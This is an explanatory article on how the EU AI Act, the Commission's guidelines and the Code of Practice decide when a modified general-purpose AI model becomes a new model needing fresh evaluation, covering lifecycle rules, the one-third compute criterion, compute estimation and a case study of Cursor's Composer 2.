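# When a modified general-purpose AI model needs a fresh evaluation under the EU AI Act

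## The law, the guidelines and the Code: what governs a changed model

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 August 2024, places duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models. These models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, can do many tasks, including writing, programming, translating and answering questions. Suppliers of the most advanced models must also evaluate them, which means running structured tests of what a model can do and what harm could follow. Models keep changing after those tests. Their makers train them further and connect them to new tools, and other companies fine-tune them, which means continuing the training on a smaller set of data chosen for a particular purpose. Old test results may then describe a version that nobody uses any more.

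No article of the Act deals directly with this situation. A fresh evaluation can become due in three ways:

- A company places a new model on the EU market.
- A company modifies another company's model so heavily that it becomes the "provider" of the result, the Act's word for whoever must answer for a model.
- The original provider's case for the model's safety stops holding, because the model or its use has changed.

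Under the law, the guidelines and the Code, an evaluation is mandatory only for a general-purpose AI model "with systemic risk", a class that covers the most advanced models. Anyone who modifies a general-purpose model outside this class has at most documentation and copyright duties under these rules, and usually has neither.

### Three documents of unequal force

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it binds the companies it covers in every member state without national legislation. Chapter V contains the rules on general-purpose models. Only the European Commission can enforce them, which it does through its AI Office.

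The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how the Commission interprets Chapter V of the Act. They do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on them, so a company that interprets the Act differently should expect to defend its view to the Commission first. The Commission can also amend or withdraw the guidelines without going back to Parliament and the Council. The figures that decide whether a modifier has become a provider could change this way, because they come from the guidelines and not from the Act.

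The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) lists three chapters: Transparency, Copyright, and Safety and Security. Any provider of a general-purpose model can use the first two. The third, which contains the commitments on evaluating and re-evaluating models, is relevant only to "the small number of providers of the most advanced models", according to the European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page.

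A provider that signs the Code can cite its adherence as evidence that it complies with the Act, and the European Commission then focuses on checking that it keeps its commitments. A provider that doesn't sign must show compliance by other means, such as an analysis of the gaps between its own measures and the Code's. The Commission has told these providers that they may receive more requests for information, including about modifications they make over a model's lifetime. Refusing to sign therefore does little to help a company that often updates its models keep those changes private.

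Signing the Code gives a provider no immunity either. Adhering to it does not create a legal presumption that the provider meets the Act, as compliance with a harmonised standard would. Harmonised standards are technical norms that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, and the Commission treats the Code as a temporary tool until they exist.

### The main terms and the two thresholds

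Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be used in many different products. The definition includes no test that a company could run on its own model, so the Commission's guidelines add one based on computing power. The test uses the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) that go into training the model. Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. The total is typically proportional to the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) multiplied by the number of training examples, so it reflects both the size of the model and the amount of data.

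Under the Commission's indicative criterion, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. That threshold is roughly the compute developers use to train a model with one billion parameters on a large body of data. The criterion has exceptions. A model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even though it produces text. Models below the threshold still count as general-purpose if, exceptionally, they prove broadly capable.

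Systemic risk is a narrower idea. Article 3(65) defines it as a risk that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, has a significant effect on the EU market and can spread at scale. The effect may come from the model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those "recorded in the most advanced models". The threshold therefore rises as the best models improve, and the Commission does not treat it as fixed.

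Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the other threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. It may argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. Planned safeguards do not help the provider's case at this stage because, in the Commission's view, a model that needs them still poses systemic risk.

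| | 10^23 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The guidelines, not binding | Article 51(2) of the Act, binding |
| Effect | Indicates a general-purpose model, if the model also generates language, or images or video from text | Creates a presumption of high-impact capabilities, and so of systemic risk |
| Main duties that follow | Article 53 | Articles 53 and 55 |
| Exception above the line | The model can do only narrow tasks | The Commission accepts the provider's arguments |
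| Exception below the line | The model is broadly capable all the same | The model's capabilities match the most advanced, or the Commission designates it |

Under Article 3(3), a provider is a person or body that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. This applies whether or not the provider charges for the model, and wherever its offices are. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. This includes offering it as a download, through an application programming interface (API, a channel through which other software calls the model) or through a chatbot on a website. Purely internal use also counts if it is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU.

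Because a model is placed on the market only when it is made available "for the first time", a company that updates a model already on sale does not place it on the market again unless the update amounts to a new model. Whether it does depends largely on who made the change.

### Only Article 55 demands evaluations

Article 53 applies to providers of general-purpose models at every level of capability. In the plain-language summary that the European Commission published alongside its guidelines, a provider must:

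- keep technical documentation on the model and give it to the AI Office on request;
- give companies that build products on the model the information they need to understand its capabilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. Providers of free and open-source models can be exempt from the two documentation duties and from appointing a representative, but only if their model carries no systemic risk.

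Article 53 requires the provider to keep current technical documentation that covers the model's testing process and evaluation results. A provider could hardly write this without having tested something, but the article does not prescribe a protocol or an adversarial test, and it does not require the provider to repeat a test after a change.

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to "perform model evaluation" with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*). They must conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

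Suppose a software company fine-tunes a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train and sells the result as an assistant for lawyers. The company will almost certainly not become the provider of a general-purpose model, because the European Commission's test requires a modification that uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission expects most fine-tuning and minor adaptation to fall outside the provider duties. If the company did pass that threshold, it would have to meet the duties in Article 53. It would still not have to evaluate the model under Article 55, because the combined compute would be far below 10^25 FLOP, unless the model rivalled the most advanced ones or the Commission designated it. The evaluation duty therefore applies to a modified model only if the change is very large and the model is also among the most advanced.

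### What recitals 97 and 109 leave open

Recitals are the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU regulation. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but recitals impose no duties of their own. Two of the AI Act's recitals concern modified models. Recital 97 states that general-purpose models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models". Under recital 109, the duties of a provider who modifies a model "should be limited to that modification or fine-tuning". For example, the provider could add information about the change, including new sources of training data, to the existing technical documentation.

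Together, the recitals establish that a modification can produce a new model and that its provider need not document the whole model again. Neither the recitals nor the articles specify how large a change must be before the model is new. Before the guidelines appeared, the law firm note Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* called it likely that anyone who fine-tunes an existing model to create a new one would be its provider, but acknowledged that this was "not explicit in the Act". That reading leaves open when fine-tuning creates a new model. If the slightest fine-tuning is enough, thousands of small firms become providers, whereas a rule that counts only training from scratch could let a company retrain a model extensively without taking on any obligations for the result.

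In its guidelines, the Commission acknowledged the gap and chose a position between those extremes. It started from the Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product rules, under which a product may count as new after "important changes or overhauls" to its performance, purpose or type. For models, it decided that a modifier becomes the provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines use the amount of compute the modifier used as the indicator of such a change, but nothing in the Act guarantees that this amount tracks how much the model has changed in those respects.

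The rules for the original provider have a similar gap. Under Recital 114, providers of models with systemic risk should "continuously assess and mitigate systemic risks" over the model's whole lifecycle, but the recital doesn't specify how large a change calls for new tests. The European Commission suggests combining ongoing measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions. The Code provides the detail in its commitments to reassess a model and update the safety justification.

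### The dates, and what the 2026 amendments left alone

The duties and the powers to enforce them began a year apart:

- **2 August 2025:** The obligations in Articles 53 and 55 began to apply.
- **2 August 2026:** The Commission gained its powers to demand information, evaluate models itself, order corrective measures and impose fines.
- **2 August 2027:** Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply by this date.

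The obligations still applied during the year without enforcement, so a provider that skipped a required evaluation in early 2026 was already in breach, though the Commission could not yet act on it. The extra time for older models covers their entire lifecycle, so a provider that updates its own pre-August 2025 model keeps the 2027 deadline. By the same logic, a downstream modifier whose changes create a new model would get no extension if it first supplies that model after August 2025.

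The EU amended the Act a week before its rules on models became enforceable. The Official Journal published the Digital Omnibus on AI on 24 July 2026, as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It took effect on 27 July, and Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes it as the first formal set of amendments since the Act's adoption. The Omnibus is best known for postponing some rules to December 2027 and August 2028, but those rules cover high-risk AI systems, which are finished products and applications in sensitive fields, not the models inside them. The rules on models became enforceable on schedule, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported on 2 August.

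The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changes only one provision in Chapter V, Article 56(6) on codes of practice. Articles 51 to 55, including the 10^25 threshold and the duty to evaluate, are unchanged. Previously, the AI Office and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where the member states sit, assessed whether a code was adequate, and the Commission could then approve it by implementing act and give it general validity across the EU. Now the Commission makes the assessment, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, but can no longer approve the code. Parliament and the Council reasoned that codes have "limited legal effect" and did not need approval. The 2025 guidelines are out of date where they describe the old arrangement. The amendment removes one way the Code's rules on re-evaluating changed models could have gained force beyond the companies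 that sign it.

The Omnibus restates the rule that high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates come under the Act once they undergo "significant changes in their designs". Parliament and the Council added no equivalent rule for general-purpose models, so how large a change must be to matter is still left to the Commission's guidelines and, if a provider contests them, to the Court.

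## First step: who made the change, and is it still the same model?

The first thing to establish about any change is who made it. In the Commission's view, a model can remain the same model however heavily its original provider retrains it. A different company that did identical work could become the provider of a modified model, with its own duties.

### A model begins with its large pre-training run

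Developers build a large language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from a very large amount of data. In post-training, developers refine it, for example by fine-tuning or by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Both stages adjust the model's parameters, also called weights.

Under paragraphs 22 to 24 of the European Commission's guidelines, a model's "lifecycle" begins at the start of the large pre-training run, the foundational run on a large amount of data that builds the model's general capabilities. Any smaller experimental runs before it do not start the lifecycle. From then on, anything the provider does to the model, or has someone else do on its behalf, is part of the same lifecycle and does not create a new model, whether it happens before or after release.

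Two versions are the same model if they share a provider and a pre-training run, even if the second is far more capable and has a different name.

The European Commission finds it hard at present to say which changes should make a version a new model. Providers blur the line between models when they distil them (train one on the outputs of another), quantise them (store the weights at lower precision to cut running costs) or merge them (combine the weights of several). In an FAQ for companies, the Commission adds that providers often make small changes after release, and sometimes larger ones that they market under a new name. "For now", it treats every version that descends from the same training run by the same provider as the same model, to give companies legal certainty. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's Joint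 Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) explored measuring changes in behaviour instead.

The provider is better placed than others to know whether a model is legally new, because it knows how it trained its models and others often don't. The Commission acknowledges that a branded "release" is not necessarily a new model and that telling whether it is one may require non-public technical details. A customer who reads a launch announcement may therefore have no way of knowing whether the product is legally new.

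Even a heavily updated model remains subject to the Act. In law it is still the same model, so any requirement to run new tests after an update comes from the provider's duties on documentation and systemic risk, which continue throughout the model's lifecycle.

### The one-third criterion does not cover a provider's own updates

The one-third criterion determines only whether a company that modifies another provider's model has become a provider itself. The Commission applies it to downstream actors, whom it describes as "distinct from the original provider and not acting on its behalf". The criterion doesn't apply to the original provider, which is already a provider, and it isn't a general test of when a changed model becomes a new one.

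Suppose a provider trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and later uses another 2 × 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning. It still has the same model, even though the added compute is two thirds of the original. If another company downloaded the weights and did the same reinforcement learning, it would exceed one third of the original compute (10^25 FLOP) and, by the Commission's criterion, become the provider of the modified model.

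The misreading probably comes from a draft. In April 2025 the EU AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines* (2025) proposed a compute test for a provider's own changes as well. A change by the same company would produce a "distinct model", rather than a "model version", if it used more than a third of the compute threshold for the relevant class. That meant roughly 3 × 10^21 FLOP for the general duties, because the draft set the threshold for general-purpose models at 10^22, and roughly 3 × 10^24 for the duties on systemic risk. Each distinct model would have needed its own documentation and systemic risk assessment. In the example above, the reinforcement learning would have used several times more compute than either amount.

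Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models* told providers that, under the draft guidelines, heavy fine-tuning of an existing model could require them to write separate technical documentation. This described the draft fairly, but the Commission left the test out of the final guidelines in July. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the draft and final texts, states that the compute threshold for new models now "applies only to downstream actors".

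Only downstream operators need to consider whether their work belongs to the original model's lifecycle or is a significant change that creates a new model, because even a very significant change by the original provider stays within the lifecycle. Some commentary on the final text is less clear about this. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), from the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, encourages both providers and downstream operators to consider the question.

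The Commission expects a provider that updates its own model to monitor cumulative training compute throughout the model's lifecycle, because the model can cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold after release. For example, if a provider trained a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and later adds 3 × 10^24, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^25. It is still the same model, but it is now presumed to carry systemic risk, so the provider must notify the Commission and evaluate the model.

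### Four questions to ask in order

The Commission has not published a flowchart, but its guidelines and FAQ support a sequence of four questions.

1. **Did the change involve a new large pre-training run?** If it did, a new model begins, and the company that develops it and places it on the market is its provider. If not, go on to the next question.
2. **Who did the work?** If it was the original provider acting for itself, the model is the same one and the one-third criterion is irrelevant.
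3. **If another company did it, was it acting on the original provider's behalf?** Work by a contractor counts as the provider's own.
4. **Who controls the weights?** A company that holds the weights and changes them for its own purposes is a downstream modifier, and the one-third criterion applies to it. If the original provider keeps control, the change may count as the provider's.

The fourth question comes from footnote 12 of the European Commission's guidelines, which gives fine-tuning through an API as an example. The Commission says there that control of the weights "may" be an important factor and that each case needs its own assessment.

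Contracts can make the second and third questions difficult. Suppose an insurer pays the original provider to fine-tune a model, then sells the result under the insurer's own name. The provider's engineers did the work, which suggests that the lifecycle continues. But the insurer also fits the Act's definition of a provider, because it had a model developed and markets it under its own name. The European Commission says only that it must decide case by case under whose authority a model was trained, and that it can take contracts into account. The paragraphs on lifecycles and downstream modifiers don't mention corporate groups, so it is also unclear whether a subsidiary that retrains its parent's model is a separate actor.

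### Five common changes

A provider sells version 4 of its model and six months later releases version 4.1, made by further reinforcement learning on the same base. Version 4.1 is the same model as version 4, and would be even if the provider had called it version 5.

**A new base model.** If the provider does a new pre-training run, the result is a new model with its own lifecycle, even if its name suggests an update to an earlier one. The draft guidelines said this explicitly, while the final version implies it by treating pre-training as the start of the lifecycle.

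The difficult cases lie between these two. A provider might train a finished base model on several trillion more words of general text, or copy its weights into a larger network and continue training. The Commission counts "any subsequent development" downstream of the first run as part of the same model, which suggests that neither step creates a new one. Yet either could also fit its description of a foundational run that builds general capabilities on a large amount of data. The guidelines give no figure for what counts as "large" and no rule for runs that start from existing weights, so a provider could argue either way.

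**A customer that fine-tunes through an API.** Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* contrasts OpenAI, which fine-tuned its own GPT-3.5 for ChatGPT, with a retailer that fine-tunes GPT-3.5 for a chatbot for its customers. OpenAI, the original provider, plainly made the first change. It is harder to say who made the second if the retailer works through an API, because the retailer typically uploads examples and the provider's servers do the training. The retailer chooses the data and the purpose but never holds the weights.

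Footnote 12 suggests that the original provider counts as the one who modified the model. This hardly matters to the retailer, which would almost never use a third of the original compute and so would not become a provider anyway. It matters more to the provider of a model with systemic risk. If customers' fine-tuned versions are part of that model's lifecycle, the provider's continuing risk assessment has to take account of thousands of variants whose training data other people chose.

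**A firm that retrains downloaded weights** is clearly a downstream modifier, because it is not the original provider, does not act for it and has full control of its copy. Whether it becomes a provider depends on the one-third criterion. If the firm uses the weights only as the starting point for a very large training run of its own, the uncertainty about new pre-training runs applies again, but a run that large might well pass the one-third mark anyway.

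The guidelines are least clear about **distilled or merged models**. The European Commission mentions distillation and merging as reasons to understand "model" broadly, which suggests that a provider's small distilled version belongs to the same model as the large one. But the small model has different weights and often a different architecture, and the provider may have put it through its own large pre-training run before distillation. By the descent test, it would then be a separate model. The rules for counting compute don't settle the question, because they exclude the compute used to train the parent "whether or not" the parent and the distilled model are the same model, so the Commission evidently thinks both are possible.

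Merging raises a similar problem. If a provider averages two fine-tuned versions of one base model, the result stays within that model's lifecycle. If it merges models from two different pre-training runs, the guidelines do not establish whether the result continues one lifecycle, continues both or starts a third. When an outside firm merges two companies' models, it is also unclear which is the "original model" whose compute the firm should compare with its own.

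### Updates to older models share the grace period

The breadth of the lifecycle rule most immediately affects models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, because their providers have until August 2027 to comply and this extra time also covers later updates.

Suppose a provider released a model in the EU in June 2025 and launches a much stronger version, trained from the same base, in December 2026. Under the European Commission's interpretation, the new version is a later stage of a model already on the market, so the provider's deadline is still August 2027, including for the evaluations that Article 55 requires if the model has systemic risk. The Commission accepts this in its FAQ, noting that the transitional period may still apply to a "release" happening now. A provider that kept building on one old base could therefore release stronger versions for two years before the Act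 required it to evaluate any of them.

This would probably have been harder under the April 2025 draft, because a large enough update would have counted as a distinct model. If that model was first sold in 2026, it would not have been on the market before August 2025.

The relevant date is when the model first reached the EU market, not when its pre-training run took place. A provider that had finished training a model by 2 August 2025 but had not yet released it gets no extra time, although the European Commission invites such providers to tell the AI Office if they expect difficulties. The same applies to a model that was on sale only outside the EU before that date.

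A provider that relies on the grace period should be able to prove that its model qualifies. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) advises companies to confirm which of their models are already subject to the rules and to document why. In practice, this requires records that trace each release to a pre-training run and a first EU release date. Even after August 2027, the Commission does not expect providers to retrain older models, or make them unlearn data, where this is impossible for past actions or where retrieving the information would be a disproportionate burden. The provider must use its copyright policy and its summary of training content to disclose and justify such gaps.

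Another company that makes a major change to an older model probably gets no such extra time, though the point is not settled. Clifford Chance (2025) concludes that the rules should apply from 2 August 2025 to a third party that significantly changes such a model, but expects questions about how this works in practice. The Commission refers to the provider of "the modified" model rather than calling the result a new model, so a modifier could argue that the model was already on the market in time. The counterargument is that a company that has just become a provider had no existing product for the grace period to protect.

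### Whether the model or the system changed

All of this assumes that the model itself changed. The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is a model with further components such as a user interface. Many changes to AI products do not change the model's weights. For example, a company might rewrite the instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation, connect it to a search engine, or add a filter that blocks certain answers.

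In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) argue that the boundary between models and systems is too vague for how much regulators rely on it. They screened 896 academic papers, of which 37 met their criteria, and manually reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms, with some double counting. Many of the model definitions describe a model only as part of a system, or define a subtype such as the general-purpose model without first explaining what a model is. They argue that this makes it unclear whether some modifications affect the model or the components around it, and therefore which company is responsible for them.

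They propose defining a model as its trained parameters and architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface that processes inputs and outputs. Under these definitions, the new instructions or filter in the examples above would change the system but not the model. The definitions are less useful for telling one version of a model from another. Fine-tuning changes the trained parameters, so if any difference in parameters made a different model, every fine-tuned version would be a different model. The Commission adopted its lifecycle rule to avoid having to decide when a changed model becomes a different one.

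The European Commission states in its FAQ that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive when the Commission designates a model as having systemic risk. Tools can therefore affect a model's legal classification even when nobody has retrained it. But a downstream company that connects a model to powerful new tools uses no training compute, so it stays below the one-third threshold whatever the effect on risk.

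Changing a system can have legal consequences even when the model inside it legally stays the same. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report on the Act's separate rules for "substantial modification" of systems, warns that a change can move a system into a stricter risk category, for example when a company adapts a tool for use in a high-risk area. A high-risk system that is substantially modified may need a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply in December 2027, a company that substantially modifies its high-risk recruitment software may need to have it assessed again.

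## Calculating compute and applying the one-third test

The one-third criterion stands in for the European Commission's legal test of a significant change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Few companies could apply that test directly, because they would have to measure both versions of the model and then decide how much difference is enough. Comparing two compute figures is easier. A modifier meets the criterion if

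compute used for the modification ÷ compute used to train the original model > 1/3

The Commission calls this criterion "indicative". For its other indicative test, the 10^23 FLOP line for general-purpose models, it gives exceptions both above and below the line. It lists none for modifications, though it says that every case needs its own assessment. A modifier above the one-third threshold could presumably argue that its model had hardly changed, since the legal test requires a significant change, and the AI Office could argue that a modification below the threshold had changed a model a great deal. Either would need evidence about the model itself.

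### Why a third, and why a share

The European Commission expects a modification this large to change a model enough to justify each group of provider duties. Regulators and companies that build on the model may need to know about its new properties, which justifies the documentation duties. The modifier has probably used a lot of new data, so a copyright policy and a summary of training content become relevant. If the original model carries systemic risk, the Commission argues that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how so large a change would affect that risk. The Commission offers no calculation or experiment to show that changes become significant at a third rather than a tenth or a half.

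The Commission set the threshold as a share of the original compute, rather than a fixed amount, to treat models equally however many parameters they have. Training on a given quantity of data takes more compute for a model with more parameters, so a fixed limit would allow much less additional data for a large model than for a small one. Under the one-third criterion, a small model has a lower threshold, but modifying it also takes less compute.

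Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (words and fragments of words). Further training of all the weights leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so that number cancels out of the ratio between the modifier's compute and the original developer's. The test is therefore whether the modifier trained on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer.

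The one-third test treats models less equally when their developers used different amounts of data. One reference model in the Commission's annex has 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, and another has 2.5 billion parameters and 12 trillion tokens. Because the limit on further training tokens depends only on the original number, a modifier could train the first model on 12 trillion more tokens before reaching a third of its original compute, but the second on only 4 trillion.

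### A forward-looking rule and an early case

In July 2025 the European Commission acknowledged that few modifications might meet the criterion at the time. It called the rule "primarily forward-looking" and expected more modifiers to become providers as they used more compute.

A clear candidate appeared eight months later in Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a coding model. Cursor, a company best known for its AI code editor, built it from the weights of Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor continued the pre-training on a large body of data, mostly code, and then applied large-scale reinforcement learning on software tasks.

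eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reported a statement by Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, that only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base. If the other three quarters were Cursor's, the modification used about three times the original compute, or nine times the Commission's threshold. The next version, Composer 2.5, started from the same Kimi weights, and Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) put Cursor's share of the total at 85%. That is 5.7 times the original compute and 17 times the threshold.

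Neither figure was calculated under the Commission's counting rules, but Composer 2 would fall below one third only if those rules excluded about eight ninths of Cursor's compute.

Passing a third is not enough to place the duties on Cursor, because they apply only to general-purpose models on the EU market. Cursor describes Composer 2 as specialised for software engineering. In its April 2025 draft, the EU AI Office gave a model trained only on code as an example of one that might be too narrow to count as general-purpose. The Commission's final list of narrow models omits this example, and the Commission treats code as a form of text. Composer 2 also began as a general model, and further training on code did not necessarily remove its other abilities. Cursor would probably need test results to show that the model had become narrow.

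The case also weakens one of the Commission's reasons, because a modifier could pass the one-third threshold without using much data that matters for copyright. In reinforcement learning, much of the compute can go into generating and scoring the model's own attempts rather than processing new material from outside.

### How a fixed limit became a ratio

The EU AI Office's April 2025 consultation paper set fixed limits on the compute a modifier could use. Its phrase "a third of the training compute threshold for the original model" refers to a third of the legal threshold for the model's class, as the figures beside it show. The wording is easy to misread as a third of the original model's compute.

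| | April 2025 draft | July 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Modifying an ordinary general-purpose model | A third of 10^22 FLOP, about 3.3 × 10^21 | A third of the original model's compute |
| Modifying a model with systemic risk | A third of 10^25 FLOP, about 3.3 × 10^24 | A third of the original model's compute |
| Taking an ordinary model past 10^25 FLOP in total | Modifier presumed to be the provider of a model with systemic risk | No equivalent rule |
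| Status of the test | Presumption | Indicative criterion |
| Tolerance | Approximations that change the result by less than 5% | Overall error of up to 30% |

The final guidelines keep the fixed limits as a fallback for modifiers who cannot find out or estimate the original compute. One of these limits is ten times higher than in April because the Commission also raised the threshold for general-purpose models from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* highlights this threshold change.

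The European Commission explains that increase in a footnote. Both thresholds rest on estimates for real models with about one billion parameters. In April the AI Office used four models, with estimates from 3 × 10^21 to 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Academic groups or non-profits had trained several of the models below 10^23 FLOP only for research, and the Commission decided that these were unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. Its final list has eight models, with estimates from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

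In July the Commission also dropped the EU AI Office's April assumption that, "as of today", no downstream modification significantly changed systemic risk. It kept only the weaker remark that few modifications may meet the criterion.

### What counts as training compute

The European Commission defines training compute in two ways. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it is the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. For a model with systemic risk, it is the cumulative compute, which includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. A company must also use the cumulative figure to check whether a model has systemic risk, so an ordinary model can have two compute figures, a narrower one for the one-third criterion and a broader one for the 10^25 threshold.

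These definitions are hard to find in the text dated 18 July 2025 because its cross-references are wrong. The one-third criterion cites paragraph 115 for the definition of training compute, which is in paragraph 118. Elsewhere the text places the criterion in paragraph 60, but it is in paragraph 63. The cause seems to be that the numbers 21, 42 and 59 each mark what looks like part of the preceding paragraph, so references to later paragraphs are off by one, two or three, depending on where they point. That text is an annex to a communication approving the content of a draft. The European Commission's page for *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offers the guidelines separately in all 24 official languages. A company that cites a paragraph to the AI Office should take the number from the version published there.

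The two definitions can give very different compute totals for **synthetic data**. Developers often have a model generate training examples and keep only the best. Under the cumulative definition, a developer whose examples are not publicly accessible must count the compute for generating all of them, including those it discards. In the European Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the top 10, and the compute for all 100 counts.

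The discarded samples can account for most of the total compute. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, while training on it takes roughly six. If the samples are equally long and come from a model the same size as the one being trained, generating 100 takes 200 units of compute and training once on the best 10 takes 60. The cumulative figure is therefore 260 units, though the direct figure is arguably only 60 because generating a sample does not update any parameters.

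The choice of definition can therefore determine whether a modification exceeds the one-third threshold. If the 60 units of training in that example equal 10% of the original compute, the modification counts as 10% under the direct definition, well below the threshold, but 43% under the cumulative one.

Reinforcement learning raises the same problem, and the Commission's counting rules do not mention it by name. Cursor used separate groups of machines to generate attempts and to update the weights. For a model with systemic risk, the generated attempts most resemble private synthetic data, so their compute should count. For an ordinary model, a modifier could argue that only the machines updating the weights directly contributed to parameter updates. The AI Office could reply that there would be no update without the attempts. Modifiers that rely heavily on reinforcement learning would do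 well to calculate their total both with and without the compute used to generate attempts.

When a developer merges several models or starts from weights that someone else has trained, the European Commission includes the compute used to produce those weights in the new model's cumulative total. The sensible reading is that this inherited compute counts toward the finished model's total, which matters for the 10^25 threshold, but not toward the modifier's contribution in the one-third test. Otherwise, every modifier would have to add all of the original model's compute to its own, and even the smallest fine-tune would exceed a third.

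The Commission lists several kinds of compute that need not count towards the cumulative total:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- evaluations and red-teaming (adversarial testing) that only diagnose the model;
- research that improves the model only through what people learned from it, including failed experiments;
- training the parent model in distillation;
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning;
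- recalculating intermediate results to save memory.

Several of these appear in Cursor's report. Before settling on a method, Cursor tried its continued pre-training on a smaller Qwen model at three levels of compute, each followed by an identical round of reinforcement learning. These runs helped Cursor choose a method but did not change Composer 2's weights, so they would not count. The runs on CursorBench, the company's own test of coding ability, would not count either. Cursor also trained extra layers to make the model produce text faster. That compute probably counts, despite its purpose, because the training updated parameters.

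The exclusion for distillation could matter more than the others. A modifier might train a weak model on the private outputs of a much stronger one. The compute used to generate those outputs would count towards the cumulative total, but the far larger amount used to train the stronger model would not.

### Two ways to estimate it

Companies may use any method that is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30%. The European Commission describes two. The hardware-based approach starts from the machines:

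C = N · L · H · U

- **C** is the training compute in FLOP.
- **N** is the number of graphics processing units (GPUs) or other chips.
- **L** is how long they ran, in seconds.
- **H** is the theoretical peak performance of one chip, in FLOP per second.
- **U** is the average utilisation, the fraction of that peak that the chips achieved.

One of the Commission's reference models took 200,000 GPU hours on Nvidia A100 chips. Multiplying by 3,600 gives 7.2 × 10^8 GPU seconds, which is N · L. With a peak of 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the total is about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

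The architecture-based approach starts from the model and the data. Training consists of repeated passes: a forward pass produces a prediction, and a backward pass works out how to adjust the parameters. Compute is the number of full passes multiplied by the operations in each. For a large, dense language model this comes to approximately

C ≈ 6 · P · D

where **P** is the number of parameters and **D** is the number of training tokens. "Dense" means that the model uses all its parameters for every token. Repeated data counts each time. Another of the Commission's reference models has 2.6 billion parameters, and its developer went through 61 billion tokens 164 times. D is therefore about 10 trillion, and the result is roughly 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

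Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design rather than a dense one, which means they divide their parameters into groups and use only some of them for each token. According to Cursor, Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters but activates 32 billion at a time. In April the EU AI Office defined P as the number of parameters active in each pass. In July the Commission changed P to the total number of parameters but limited the formula to "some dense" models.

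Overlooking that limit would give a badly wrong figure for Kimi. For each trillion tokens, the formula gives 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP with total parameters and 1.9 × 10^23 with active parameters, a difference of more than 30 times. The second figure is much closer to the number of operations the chips perform, and it follows from the Commission's general rule of counting the operations in each pass. The error would largely cancel out in the one-third ratio if the modifier made it in both parts of the ratio, but not in a comparison with a fixed threshold such as 10^25 FLOP. Kimi would appear to pass that threshold after fewer than two trillion tokens.

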